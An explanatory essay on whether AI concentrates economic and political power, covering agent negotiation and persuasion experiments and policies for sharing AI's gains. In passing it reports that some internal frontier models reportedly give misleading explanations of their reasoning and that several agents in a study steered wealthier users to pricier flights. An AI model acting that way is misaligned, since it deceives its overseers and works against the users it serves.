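If the 30,000 simultaneous agents on one internal platform at Anthropic run around the clock, they work about 5 million hours a week, as much as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. That would be roughly three-fifths of the hours worked by the 205,000 or so employees of Google's parent company. The agents would work about 25 hours for each hour of staff time if Anthropic had 5,000 employees, and about 13 if it had 10,000.

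But an agent's hour is not worth the same as a person's. An agent can write in a minute what would take a programmer all morning, but agent hours, like tokens, include a lot of repetition. For example, several agents may try the same problem so that staff can keep the best attempt. Staff hours include deciding what to work on and which results to trust, and these decisions matter more as the number of agents grows.

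Some employees want future frontier models to stay inside the laboratories because they consider them too dangerous to sell. That would prevent customers from misusing the models, but it would also give a few companies sole use of the best machine thinking. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Axios's sources also said that some of the most advanced internal models give misleading explanations of their reasoning. If so, even the staff may have less control over these models than their position suggests.

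### Whether access is spreading

Open-weight models spread access the most, because nobody can cut off a company that has its own copy and somewhere to run it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. Their supply depends on developers choosing to publish them. Alibaba, for example, has published many of its Qwen models but sells Qwen4-Max only as a service.

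Competition and falling prices also help. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1. In October, Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on one index of AI ability at 60% of the cost per task, but its price was introductory. At double that price, Argon would have cost about 20% more than Astra. Epoch found signs that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. A shortage would favour customers who can outbid the rest, but there was no obvious sign by November that one had pushed up list prices.

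American export controls forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely, according to LaC News24. A Chinese company can therefore still rent access, though the chips' owner or the owner's government might cut it off. Chinese chips are not close to filling the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

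The case for safety restrictions depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's models handicap them against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If attackers will have similar abilities in four months, a restriction mainly gives defenders time, and is worthwhile only if they use it well. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a search that produced patches for 948 possible flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Everyone who installs those patches benefits, including people who will never get access to the model.

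The four-month lag of open-weight models is also measured only against closed models that outsiders can test. If laboratories hold back their strongest models, the measured lag could shrink while the gap grows between the models their own staff use and those available to everyone else.

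## Whether more machine thinking wins more influence

Models that laboratories keep for their own staff, or sell only to approved users, bring power only if better thinking helps people get their way. How much it helps depends on the contest. Most of business and politics falls between chess, where extra thinking largely determines who wins, and a coin toss, where it makes no difference.

Economists describe this with a contest function. If one side puts in effort *x* and the other puts in *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

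*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The exponent *m* says how much extra effort counts. When *m* is 0, each side wins half the time whatever it does.

| *m* | Chance of winning with twice as much thinking | Chance of winning with 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 61% |

Much of the disagreement about concentrated AI is about the value of *m*. People who expect the owner of the most chips to win everything assume that *m* is near or above 1, while people who expect courts and elections to carry on much as before assume it is near 0. Both could be right, because *m* may differ between arenas.

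In this formula, only the ratio between the two sides matters, so giving everyone ten times as much thinking changes nobody's chances. The formula also treats effort as a single quantity, whereas most experiments set a better model against a worse one, so they give only a rough idea of whether *m* is large or small.

### Agents that haggle

The closest thing to a test in a real market is *Project Deal* (2026), which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published the following April. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled in an office chat channel, where nobody could help them.

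Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know that the models varied. Afterwards they exchanged their real belongings as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

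For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. Both are more than a fifth of the median price, $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison for an average difference. Some gaps were much wider. One employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

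The people with weaker agents hardly noticed. Participants rated each deal from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, almost exactly in the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus market higher and 11 ranked their Haiku market higher, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, a real preference for Opus is still possible, so the fairness ratings are the better evidence.

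The volunteers worked for Anthropic, and all the agents were versions of its model, Claude. The volunteers were trading cheap things with colleagues, so nobody had much reason to cheat. People might well notice a 12% loss on a house even if they missed a $2.50 loss on a box of ping-pong balls. The agents also chose their own deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities.

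Independent studies have mostly found that better agents get better terms, but the size of the advantage varies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models negotiate simulated sales of real products such as cars and houses. When the other side had a strong agent, sellers with weak agents received 9.5% less than sellers with strong ones, while buyers with weak agents paid only about 2% more than buyers with strong ones. Larger versions of the same model did better in both roles. By contrast, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that size clearly helped only among Google's Gemini models.

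*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, covering 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the gains only from 37.9% to 35.2%. Differences between companies' models could matter more. Alibaba's strongest model had high general test scores but kept just 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models, so those scores would have been a poor guide for a firm choosing a seller.

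The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A user may therefore gain much more by moving from a bad agent to a decent one than from a decent agent to the best.

Instructions can matter more than the model. Liang and Xu told their agents how costly delay was, and these stated levels of patience explained 90% of the variation their experiment produced in how the two sides divided the gains. Telling an agent to be patient is free, but not every instruction works. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining got no clear benefit. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analysed a large competition between AI negotiators and found that warmth was crucial to success and dominance had limited effects.

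*Agentic Interactions* (2026) compared negotiating agents that different people had instructed, and found that the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. The paper calls skill at instructing agents "machine fluency". Differences in this skill could be a new source of inequality, but they also mean the side with the most expensive model won't always win.

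### Arguing with voters

The largest experiments are on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or to one of several frontier models. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

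| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

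The AI's advantage came from quantity. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and moved opinion by roughly 14 points. With them, it made about 12 claims and moved opinion by roughly 10 points. Three times as many claims therefore had about 1.4 times the effect, which is a diminishing return.

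Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. The setting put human persuaders at some disadvantage throughout, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. They might also do better with friends, or face to face.

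Earlier work by the same group suggests that persuasion doesn't require the largest model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. A tenfold increase in training compute added only 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training were 3.5 points apart. Simply telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it information about the person added less than half a point, which counts against the common fear of AI that tailors its arguments to each voter.

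The researchers also had a small open-weight model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. More thinking at the time of use made up for the model's smaller size, and many campaigns could afford it. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate.

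### Whether persuasion lasts, adds up and survives a reply

The effects fade. In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants from the 2026 experiments again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign that reaches people in the last week before a vote needs the effect to last only until they vote.

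Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave this to future work. If one conversation still has an effect of 1.9 points after some months, ten might have an effect of 19 points if each brought something new, or barely more than 2 if the later ones only repeated the first. The question matters most for people who talk to the same assistant every day, and we can infer little about them from a single 14-minute argument.

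The experiments also gave each person only one side of the argument. If an exactly undecided voter instead heard from a full-speed AI on one side and a slowed AI on the other, and the two effects simply subtracted, the voter would end up at about 54 out of 100. In the contest function, a 54–46 split from a threefold advantage in claims implies an *m* of roughly 0.15. A hundredfold advantage would then produce a split of about two to one, but it would require 1,200 claims, more than any voter could read in 14 minutes.

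Even a small *m* for each voter can decide an election, because the winner takes the whole office. If every voter's support moved from 50 to 54, and they voted accordingly, the side with more thinking would win easily. If only one voter in twenty had these conversations, average support would move by 0.2 points, which would matter only in a very close race. Reach matters at least as much as persuasiveness, and a campaign can't extend its reach just by thinking harder.

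### Lawsuits and lobbying

Comparable experiments with AI don't exist for lawsuits or lobbying, so the best guide is what human lawyers and lobbyists achieve. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (Seron, Van Ryzin and Frankel, 2001) compared tenants who were randomly assigned a lawyer with tenants who weren't. Those with a lawyer did much better. The court made final judgments against 22% of them, compared with 51% of the tenants without one.

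The difference between a good legal team and one a hundred times larger is probably smaller. Judges decide partly on facts that no lawyer can change, and they have limited time. American federal appeals courts generally limit a side's main written argument to 13,000 words, so a rich company can spend more on improving its argument but can't submit a far longer one.

Money matters more before a trial, because the richer side can demand documents, file motions and wait. A worker with a $50,000 claim and a 90% chance of winning can expect $45,000 on average, so suing makes no sense if the case will cost $60,000. If AI cut that cost to $10,000, the case would be worth bringing. But the employer could also use AI to file more motions, which would push the worker's costs back up. Whether cheaper legal work helps the weaker side depends largely on how firmly judges limit such tactics.

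The evidence that money wins lobbying fights is weaker than many people expect. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relation between a side's resources and its success. Existing policy usually survived. The opposing sides were often broad alliances with similar resources, so the study doesn't show what would happen if one side had a hundred times the resources of the other.

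Lobbyists sell connections as well as thinking. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their income when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so their clients must have been paying partly for the connection. An AI agent can draft an amendment in seconds, but it has no such connections.

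AI may help lobbyists most where nobody opposes them. If *y* is 0, the contest function gives the other side a 100% chance of winning at any *m* above 0. Until now even large companies couldn't examine every minor rule and tax clause for something to change, but with cheap AI agents they could. Public-interest groups could watch the same clauses, but each citizen has little to gain from fighting over any one of them, so many changes would probably still go unopposed.

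### Fixed prizes and larger ones

A contest function describes a fight over something that already exists. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist's AI assistant offered to phone the columnist's internet provider and bargain for a lower bill. If the provider also uses an agent, the two can haggle at length over $10 a month that one side can gain only if the other loses it. The columnist warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses.

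When two equal sides compete for a prize in such a race, each does best to spend *m*/4 of the prize's value, given that the other does the same. If the prize is $100 and *m* is 1, each side spends $25, so together they spend half the prize's value. If thinking becomes ten times cheaper, each side buys ten times as much of it but still spends $25 and wins half the time, so the extra thinking is wasted. If thinking counts for less and *m* is 0.1, each side spends only $2.50. The contests where thinking counts most therefore also waste the most money.

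Trade is different because both sides can gain. Suppose the broken bike in Project Deal was worth $20 to its owner and $80 to the buyer. Any sale between those prices creates $60 of value, and the price determines how the two split it. At $65 the owner gains $45. At $38 the owner gains only $18, but that is still better than not selling.

Many worthwhile deals never happen because they take too much effort to arrange. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce these transaction costs dramatically. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* gives the examples of finding a contractor, comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease. Better agents can also make each deal more valuable. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain and the weakest 91.0%.

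The same agent often does both kinds of thinking. While negotiating a lease, it might discover that the landlord would accept a lower rent in return for a longer contract, which suits both sides, and then haggle over how much lower. In business, someone with a weaker agent can lose the haggling and still gain from the deal. Politics offers fewer such chances, because only one candidate can win a seat.

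### What extra thinking can't easily buy

Equal voting is the clearest limit on converting machine thinking into power, because a billionaire with a million AI agents still has only one vote. But the billionaire can seek power indirectly by using the agents to persuade other voters, find technicalities that keep some of them off the electoral roll, or help a party draft favourable laws. The limit also doesn't apply where votes depend on wealth, as they usually do among a company's shareholders.

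People's attention is limited too. Both groups of persuasion experiments used paid participants, and few people would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. A hundred rival agents can't all talk to the same voter at once. Platforms can also keep automated accounts out.

This protects people better against campaigns than against the companies that supply their assistants. OpenAI, for example, already has the attention of ChatGPT's users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could favour one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every customer had equal access. An obvious attempt would probably fail, since journalists and rivals can put the same question to several models and compare the answers. A slight bias across millions of private conversations would be much harder to detect.

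People can also have their own agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that a badly equipped agent tends to lose to a better one, but argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. A shopper's agent could, for instance, ignore sponsored results and read the cancellation terms. Someone who now faces a company's lawyers and marketing department alone would be much better off with a decent agent, even if the company had a better one.

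But giving everyone an agent wouldn't make people equal. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes unequal access to agents from differences in their quality and number. A household with one agent and a bank with 10,000 both have access. The importance of the remaining differences again depends on *m*. The negotiation studies suggest that, above a basic standard, quality matters less in a single deal than people might fear. They provide much less evidence about the number of agents, because each side usually had one.

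An agent also has to act in its user's interest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco ran 325,000 tests in which 13 models chose flights, health insurance and graduate courses for fictional users. Eight models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for poorer users who made identical requests, according to Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*. The largest average gap for flights was $198. The products were also invented. A rich traveller might prefer the more expensive flight, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone was worse off.

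That excuse doesn't apply when the user asks for the cheapest flight. The price gap then fell to about $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 but was $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and OpenAI says the version of its model used in the tests differs from its shopping product.

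Too much loyalty to the user could also be a problem. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. If Claude acts for both the buyer and the seller of a used bike, Anthropic's answer to that question will partly determine the price, and neither party will have chosen that answer.

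## Ways to spread income, access and control

Some proposals for sharing the gains from AI spread income, while others spread access to models or control over how they act. A household can receive money from an AI fund and still be unable to use a frontier model. Even a household with access to the best model may have no say in how hard the model bargains on its behalf. Economists have worked mostly on income.

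### Taxing an economy with fewer wages

Rich countries rely heavily on taxing pay. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of output:

*s* / (1 + *ε* × *s*)

Here *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If *ε* is 0.5 and labour's share is 60%, the maximum is 46% of output. If labour's share falls to 29%, the maximum falls to 25%. That is about what American governments now collect from all taxes, and reaching it would take a tax rate of about 87%.

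Korinek and Lockwood would therefore shift towards taxing consumption. Raising 25% of output from consumption alone would require adding a 37.5% tax to prices. Someone living off savings of $1 million could then buy what $727,000 used to buy, so the tax works like a one-off levy on existing wealth. It doesn't discourage investment, because it falls equally on what people buy now and what they buy later. A token tax could work the same way if it applied to households and exempted businesses, but a tax on chips would discourage investment.

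However, a billionaire who spends little would pay little consumption tax and keep the influence that comes with a fortune. The tax would also fail if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested what they earned, because nobody would be buying anything taxable. People would then have to live off a tax on that capital and decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow.

If capital of 1,000 grows by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax takes 48 of the 1,200 in the first year, and an 11% tax takes 132. But the capital grows faster under the lower tax, so that tax raises more each year from the fifteenth year on. In Korinek and Lockwood's basic model, the best rate is 4%, a common estimate of how much people discount each year of waiting. The best rate is about 11% if people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later. Both results depend on the AI systems continuing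 to pay the tax.

The Brookings Institution, which published Korinek and Lockwood's *Public finance in the age of AI*, notes that Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

### The same policies in three futures

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare a wider range of policies. In their model, thinking and physical capital, which includes chips and robots, can't easily replace each other. They consider three futures:

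- **AI remains a tool.** People's thinking stays scarce. AI's owners do well at first, but AI's share of income then shrinks towards zero and inequality falls back towards its old level.
- **AI automates some essential tasks.** People move to the others, where their work is scarce and well paid. Output rises further than in the first case and inequality may stay high for longer, but it eventually falls back too.
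- **AI automates all essential tasks.** Physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and its owners end up with nearly all income.

The table shows what each policy does if the government pays the proceeds equally to everyone.

| Policy | Ownership of capital | Income gaps at first | Income gaps in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capital shares for everyone | More equal | Smaller | Smaller |
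| Tax on capital, chips or robots | Unchanged | Smaller | Smaller |
| Permits to build chips or robots | Unchanged | Smaller | Smaller |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Not modelled | Somewhat smaller |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat smaller | Somewhat smaller |
| Tax on tokens | Unchanged | Smaller, perhaps more than with a capital tax | Unchanged |

The long-run results are the same in all three futures, but the amount of money involved differs. If capital earns 40% of all income, a 30% tax on it raises 12% of income. If capital earns everything, the same tax raises 30% of income, and people without capital have little to live on besides that revenue.

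Larsen and colleagues (2026) proposed the permits. Governments would cap the total number of chips and robots and auction the right to build them. Growiec and colleagues think the permits would be harder for companies to evade than a tax, because companies would have to pay before building anything.

A token tax stops raising much money when thinking becomes abundant, because thinking then earns a tiny share of income, as in the CES example with an elasticity of 0.5. The tax would keep raising money if a developer faced so little competition that it could keep its prices high.

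Growiec and colleagues also claim that a basic income has no effect on inequality apart from the taxes that pay for it. This is true only of absolute gaps. If two people earn 10 and 90, and each receives another 50, the richer one still has 80 more, but now has about 2.3 times as much as the other instead of 9 times. Their formulas measure incomes relative to the average, so they should also show inequality falling.

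### From Altman's equity fund to Sanders's bill

Some people inside the industry support giving everyone shares. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Large companies would pay it 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash, and every adult would receive a yearly distribution. At that rate, a company's original owners would own half of it after a little under 30 years.

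In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute" instead of basic income. Everybody would get a share of the compute behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use, resell or donate their share to cancer research. TechSpot reported that he gave no further detail. He has since said that he believes in basic income less than he once did, and prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

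In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reported that the paper also compared access to AI with literacy and electricity, and suggested higher taxes on capital gains and on companies' AI earnings. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

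Anthropic's plan, published in June, ties its measures to the unemployment rate, which was then 4.3%. At about 5%, the plan would give every child a capital account at birth and insure workers against lower wages, according to The Decoder. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. For unprecedented unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity, but says the company is "less certain about the right answers". Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has said a tax on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports.

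The United States already has something like the capital accounts. A 2025 tax law gives children born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 each, invested in American shares. If the shares return 7% a year, each child will have about $3,400 at 18. Richer families can add thousands of dollars a year, so the accounts may do little to narrow the wealth gap.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would go much further, though it has little chance of passing. It would require leading AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. That is about $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

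Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* reports that Sanders compared his proposed fund with those of Norway and Alaska, which are funded by oil revenue. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind such funds. One difference is that an oil field produces cash, whereas a fast-growing AI company may pay no dividends for years. Without dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to pay people. Selling a twentieth of its shares each year would reduce its stake from 50% to about 30% in a decade, and the public would lose votes as the stake shrank.

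A windfall clause is a smaller commitment for companies, which promise in advance to share exceptional profits, for example a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of world output. That threshold is currently more than $1 trillion, so a company would owe nothing unless its profits were higher than any in history. Korinek and Lockwood see shares, funds and windfall clauses partly as insurance, because these pay out little if AI disappoints and a lot if it replaces most work.

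### An equal share of the world's compute

Altman's slice of compute would be small today. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that is 59 kilowatt-hours each, or a continuous supply of about 7 watts. This is enough to power one LED bulb, and about a third of the roughly 20 watts a human brain uses.

This doesn't mean that everyone could have a third of an extra brain. Data centres also use electricity for cooling, storing photographs and streaming films. More importantly, power use doesn't measure thinking. A chip in Colossus 1 uses 1.4 kilowatts, as much as 70 brains, but it performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, between a tenth and a thousandth of the estimates for one brain that Restrepo cites. Neither comparison shows whether the chip can do a particular task, such as sorting an insurance claim.

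Chip time is a more useful unit. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world had the equivalent of one H100 chip for every 410 people at the end of 2025. An equal share would give each person three and a half minutes on one chip a day. At $2 an hour, that time would be worth about $43 a year, enough to buy 17 jobs at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices if each job used a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, each person's share would reach about two hours a day after three years.

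If people could sell their share, many would. A farmer with no use for three minutes of chip time would rather have the 12 cents. The businesses and laboratories that can do the most with a chip would buy these shares, so most of the compute would end up roughly where it is now. Universal basic compute would become a small basic income that rose and fell with the price of chip time. If everyone received a fixed number of minutes and the price halved each year, $43 would shrink to about $5 in three years. A fixed percentage of the world's capacity would hold its value better.

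A ban on selling would keep the compute with the people who received it, but those without a use for it would get nothing. With or without a ban, a slice of GPT-7's compute is useful only with GPT-7, and OpenAI would still decide what the model refused to do.

### Public computers and open models

Governments can also build or rent computers and let researchers, small firms and community groups use them. In May 2024, Altman predicted that countries would come to see having their own AI infrastructure as important, according to Stanford eCorner's *Global and Equitable AI Access* (2024).

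Public computing facilities are still far smaller than the largest private ones. Isambard-AI, which the British government opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly the H100 class. Colossus 2 has about 270 times as much capacity. A machine like Isambard-AI can support a lot of university research, but it can't serve a whole population or train a model that competes with those from the largest laboratories.

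California has been slow to create a public computing cluster. A 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, included one called CalCompute, but OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which revived CalCompute but only set up a group to plan it. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI's 2026 paper proposes a "Right to AI" that resembles CalCompute. It adds that OpenAI may have objected to SB 1047 mainly because a state, rather than the federal government, was writing the rules.

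Public compute works best with open-weight models, because a school with free computing time still needs a model that no company can take away. Konwinski (2026) warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that without open access, frontier research will depend on the permission of "a few individuals at a small number of private companies".

### Votes, limits and loyal agents

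Neither a dividend nor free chip time lets people decide what AI systems are for. Sanders's bill is unusual because it tries to spread control as well as income. It would create a commission that could use the fund's votes to block companies' decisions. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) also defends public stakes for their "civic dividends".

But the votes would belong to seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. A president with a loyal Senate could gain a veto over every large American AI company, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues fear in their paper on coups. Letting citizens vote directly would avoid this, though small shareholders today vote only about 30% of their shares. A public stake also need not come with any say. When the American government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel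 in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

Workers could also vote on how their companies are run. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, they elect half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side can break a tie. At an AI laboratory, this would give more power to a few thousand people who already have better access to AI than anyone else. They also know what the unreleased models can do, and some are worried, so they might make the company more careful. Worker votes would probably help the public more in ordinary companies deciding which jobs to automate, at least while those companies still have many workers.

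Governments could instead limit how much computing power any one company has. At the end of 2025, a cap of 10% of world capacity would have required Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to give up about a quarter of the world's total between them. It wouldn't have affected OpenAI, which used about 8.5% and rented nearly all of it. If the cap covered only ownership, a laboratory could still rent from ten different owners, so the rule would have to cover use as well. That might slow progress, because a large training run needs many chips under one company's control.

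The most direct way to give individuals a say is to make their AI agents legally loyal to them. Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued for a similar duty on companies that hold people's personal data. If the duty also covered AI agents, it would forbid a supplier from taking a secret commission on a flight or steering a rich user to a more expensive flight than they asked for.

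### If the owners move abroad

If a country taxes chips, companies may build their next data centre across the border, since the AI's answers can be sent back as text. Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes would often need international cooperation, which is hard to sustain. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 American companies won an exemption from its main rules.

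The best response is to tax something that can't leave the country. Land can't, but land and other natural resources account for less than 5% of income, so a tax on them couldn't yet replace taxes on pay. Customers mostly stay too, so a company can avoid a consumption tax only by giving up sales in that country. Garman (2025), whom Growiec and colleagues cite, would base companies' payments into a public fund on their domestic sales. A one-off tax on shares is harder to escape once a government has imposed it, but investors who expect a second one will invest elsewhere.

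A jurisdiction could also impose a duty of loyalty on any supplier that serves its residents, including foreign suppliers. This works well for the European Union, which is too valuable a market to abandon, but a small country might lose the service. Limits on computing power are easier to avoid, because a company can build elsewhere unless other governments adopt the same limit.

Countries with no AI companies have little to tax and no local shares to take. Growiec and colleagues point out that sending profits abroad makes a country poorer but can reduce its measured inequality, because the richest owners are foreigners. Sanders's dividend would go only to Americans. Sharing the same $350 billion among everyone in the world would give each person about $43. For most countries, open-weight models and some chips of their own are a more realistic aim than a share of the profits.

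### If whoever pays changes their mind

Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund, but it doesn't guarantee the dividend.

Companies can change their promises too. In 2019 OpenAI adopted a kind of windfall clause that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. In 2025 the company dropped the cap and gave the non-profit about 26% of its shares. The non-profit may well be better off if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but it gave up most of the extreme gains the cap was meant to capture.

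People are safer owning shares than relying on government payments, because a government would have to confiscate their property rather than skip a payment. Growiec and colleagues expect owners who pay a capital tax to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits, whereas the value of shares rises automatically with profits. Owning shares protects people only while courts and governments respect their ownership.

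A laboratory can end free access to its models as easily as OpenAI cut off Cursor. Access to open-weight models is harder to take away, though a downloaded copy slowly falls behind newer models. A later legislature could stop funding a public computer, or repeal a duty of loyalty or a limit on computing power. Votes attached to shares last longer, provided the holders keep the shares.

### If people sell, or their agent isn't loyal

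In 1992 Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold theirs for a few dollars, often to buyers who went on to control those companies. This is why Growiec and colleagues say that individual holdings of universal basic capital should not be transferable, and that nobody should be able to accumulate them.

Alaskans can spend each dividend as they like but can't sell the right to future ones. The same rule would suit universal basic compute, since someone who sold this year's chip time would still get next year's. But nobody could sell their future shares to buy a house or start a business. People could also still sell each year's chip time to the largest laboratories, so the rule would protect their income better than it would spread access.

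A disloyal agent is a harder problem, because its user may never find out. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that Balkin's duty would conflict with directors' duty to shareholders. A company that earns money from advertising can't easily put its users first. A supplier whose users pay for the agent has less of this conflict, though it might still want the agent to recommend its other products.

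Regulators could look for bias with tests like those the researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Cisco ran. Users could also run an open-weight model on a public computer, which removes the supplier's control over the model's instructions but not any bias the developer trained into it.

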